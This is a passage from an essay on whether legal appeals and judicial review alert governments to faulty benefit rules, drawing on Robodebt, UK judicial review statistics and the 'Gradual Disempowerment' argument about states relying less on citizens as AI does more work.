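*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gives the best-known account of how this could work. Political scientists had complained that the US Congress held too few investigations and so neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress had sensibly chosen to rely on "fire alarms", which are procedures that let citizens and interest groups challenge an agency's decisions and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. This takes Congress less effort than "police patrols", in which it inspects a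 sample of an agency's decisions for violations, spends much of its time on decisions that nobody minds, and still misses most violations. With fire alarms, the people affected do the searching, and legislators get the credit for helping them.

Appeals can work as an alarm only if people complain, someone reports the rulings to politicians, and an official has to answer. Most Robodebt rulings could not do this because they were private, a problem the new Australian tribunal's reporting duty is meant to fix.

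### Who complains, and who hears about it

People who appeal are not a representative sample of those an agency has wronged, because to appeal they must notice the error, believe they can win and think the money is worth the effort. The invented numbers below compare two faults in the same benefit system.

| | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 40,000 | 500 |
| Loss per person | £50 | £1,000 |
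| Total loss | £2 million | £500,000 |
| Share who appeal | 0.2% | 30% |
| Appeals | 80 | 150 |

A minister who counted appeals would fix fault B first, although fault A costs claimants four times as much. Income apportionment in Australia resembled fault A, because it lasted for decades and the typical debt was small.

A biased sample can still contain useful information. Platt and colleagues found that councils with more challenges tended to have more complaints to the ombudsman, and that challenges were more common in deprived areas. The presence of law firms doing publicly funded work did not explain the number of challenges after adjusting for local population. People therefore seem to sue more where services are worse, not simply where lawyers are looking for work. Over half the challenges concerned housing, according to *Legal challenge helps councils improve*, a summary from ISER,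 the institute where Platt worked. A legislator who relied on judicial reviews would have learned a lot about housing and much less about other services.

There are also few judicial reviews outside immigration. A case study for REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, puts them at about 2,000 a year and suggests that obstacles to access may keep people from using them enough. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) extends the theory with a model in which what legislators learn depends partly on how hard it is to sound the alarm. A difficult procedure discourages frivolous complaints, but benefit claimants who are ill or in debt may be the first to give up.

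Settlements can also lead politicians to underestimate how often claimants succeed. According to New Law Journal, Chris Grayling, then the British justice minister, told a radio programme that only 144 of 11,359 applications for judicial review in 2011 had succeeded. He took this as evidence that most of them wasted the government's time. But UK Human Rights Blog's *The true statistics behind judicial review's success rates* (2015) points out that most cases settle before a judge decides whether they can go ahead, and that a very high share of those settlements favour the claimant, so public bodies had conceded many of the cases Grayling counted as failures.

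Official figures on how such cases end are still limited, so finding out takes special research. The Public Law Project's *The Dynamics of Judicial Review Litigation* followed nearly 1,500 claims and interviewed 123 solicitors, as well as barristers and judges. For *Who Wins and Who Loses Before the Administrative Court?*, Graham (2025) had to build his own dataset to find out who won in 2024, and it covers only reported judgments.

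However, even a failed challenge can have an effect. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Report challenges Government criticism of judicial review*, researchers found that public bodies had willingly made improvements in response to points raised by people who lost. The effects of a legal challenge can also reach beyond the body that lost. After the Hillingdon ruling, councils lobbied central government intensively for the money to do what the court required.

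### When voters want the harsh rule

A more basic objection is that a government may know exactly how a rule treats people and keep it because voters like it. Most voters never appeal against a benefit decision, and many want claimants treated strictly. In 2014 the Dutch parliament voted against softening the demands for repayment of childcare benefit. If a majority wants strict rules, a minister who disregards many appeals may be following voters' wishes more closely than one who acts on them.

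This argument has some force, but voters may support the aim of a rule without knowing what it does. Someone who wants the government to recover money from cheats has not necessarily agreed that it should demand money from people who owe nothing. Appeals can show voters when a rule does this, but only if the public hears about them, so a government that keeps its losses private can't claim that voters have accepted the results.

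The stronger reply is that an agency's powers come from laws that an elected parliament passed, and it has to stay within them in every case. Mr Justice Singh gives an example in a lecture (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2017). After the 2010 election, Britain's new coalition government decided not to set up a Child Poverty Commission that an Act of that year required. The government had a fresh mandate, but ministers still had to follow the Act unless Parliament changed it.

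After a government loses a case, Parliament can openly choose the harsh rule. Australia's Parliament did something like this in 2025 when it retroactively made income apportionment lawful. Claimants may be no better off, but members have to vote for the rule in public and can lose their seats over it. Losing a case can therefore make a government more accountable even if it gets its way.

The reply is strongest when a ruling enforces the plain words of a statute. It is weaker in a case like *Johnson*, where the judges objected to the regulations themselves. Critics can fairly say that unelected judges were assessing a policy in that case, though the department had no policy reason to give for the payday problem.

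Rulings can also make it less clear who is responsible. One person told Platt and colleagues that their council would rather be ordered by a court to provide a service, because it could then say that the budget had to allow for the work. This benefits unpopular groups such as asylum seekers and homeless people, whom elected councillors may not want to be seen helping. But voters who dislike the spending will blame the judge rather than the councillors.

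### Whether governments will go on needing to listen

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep the state roughly in line with their interests in two ways. They do so explicitly, through elections and public consultation, and implicitly, because states need people to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and mostly obey the law without being forced. The paper suggests that the implicit influence may matter more.

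A government that lives on oil revenue needs less tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. Other governments could end up in a similar position if AI systems came to produce most of the wealth and do most of the work of governing. They could tax AI profits, replace officials who might refuse an order, and use automated surveillance to prevent protests. In the milder version of this future, elections and oversight boards survive but gradually lose influence. In the extreme version, the state treats people as an inconvenience to manage.

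Evidence about appeals bears mainly on the milder version. If people could still appeal and win, but their victories changed fewer and fewer rules, they would keep a democratic right that had less and less effect. Australia's Department of Human Services treated appeals much like this in Robodebt, and South Africa's grant appeals also exist formally but have little practical effect.

These cases do not establish a trend. Neither American non-acquiescence in the 1980s nor Norway's unlawful circular depended on software, and human officials did not protect the people who applied to the homelessness units Halliday studied. To support Kulveit and colleagues' argument, researchers would have to study the same kind of benefit before and after automation. They could measure how many months passed between the first adverse ruling and a change to the rule, and how many old decisions the agency reopened.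 If the delays grew after automation while the law and the budget stayed much the same, that would be evidence for part of the argument.

Appeals are much weaker evidence about whether governments' dependence on people makes them listen. The agencies in these cases were funded by ordinary taxes and employed thousands of people, yet they still disregarded rulings. When they gave in, it was usually because of a court, a new law or bad publicity, not because benefit claimants threatened to stop working or paying tax. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that courts have power only because the state needs the public's cooperation in general. That may be true, but a study of tribunal rulings can't test it.

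Australia's tax office pays for taxpayers' test cases, while its welfare department avoided a binding ruling on Robodebt. This may be because governments listen more to the people who fund them. It may also be because taxpayers with a legal dispute are likely to have better lawyers than welfare recipients, or because clear tax law helps the government collect revenue. The contrast is also imperfect, since the same tax office took refunds from thousands of families without considering their circumstances.

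Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing only the feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that they leave out conflict and collective action, and so depict a society that slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The history of automated benefits partly supports him, because organised groups won important settlements in Michigan, South Africa and Australia.

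Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice the danger and organise, because companies that profit from replacing people could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. The benefit cases can't settle this disagreement, since they come from a period when people still did most of the work and staffed the courts. They show that organised opposition can defeat an automated system under those conditions, though it may take years.
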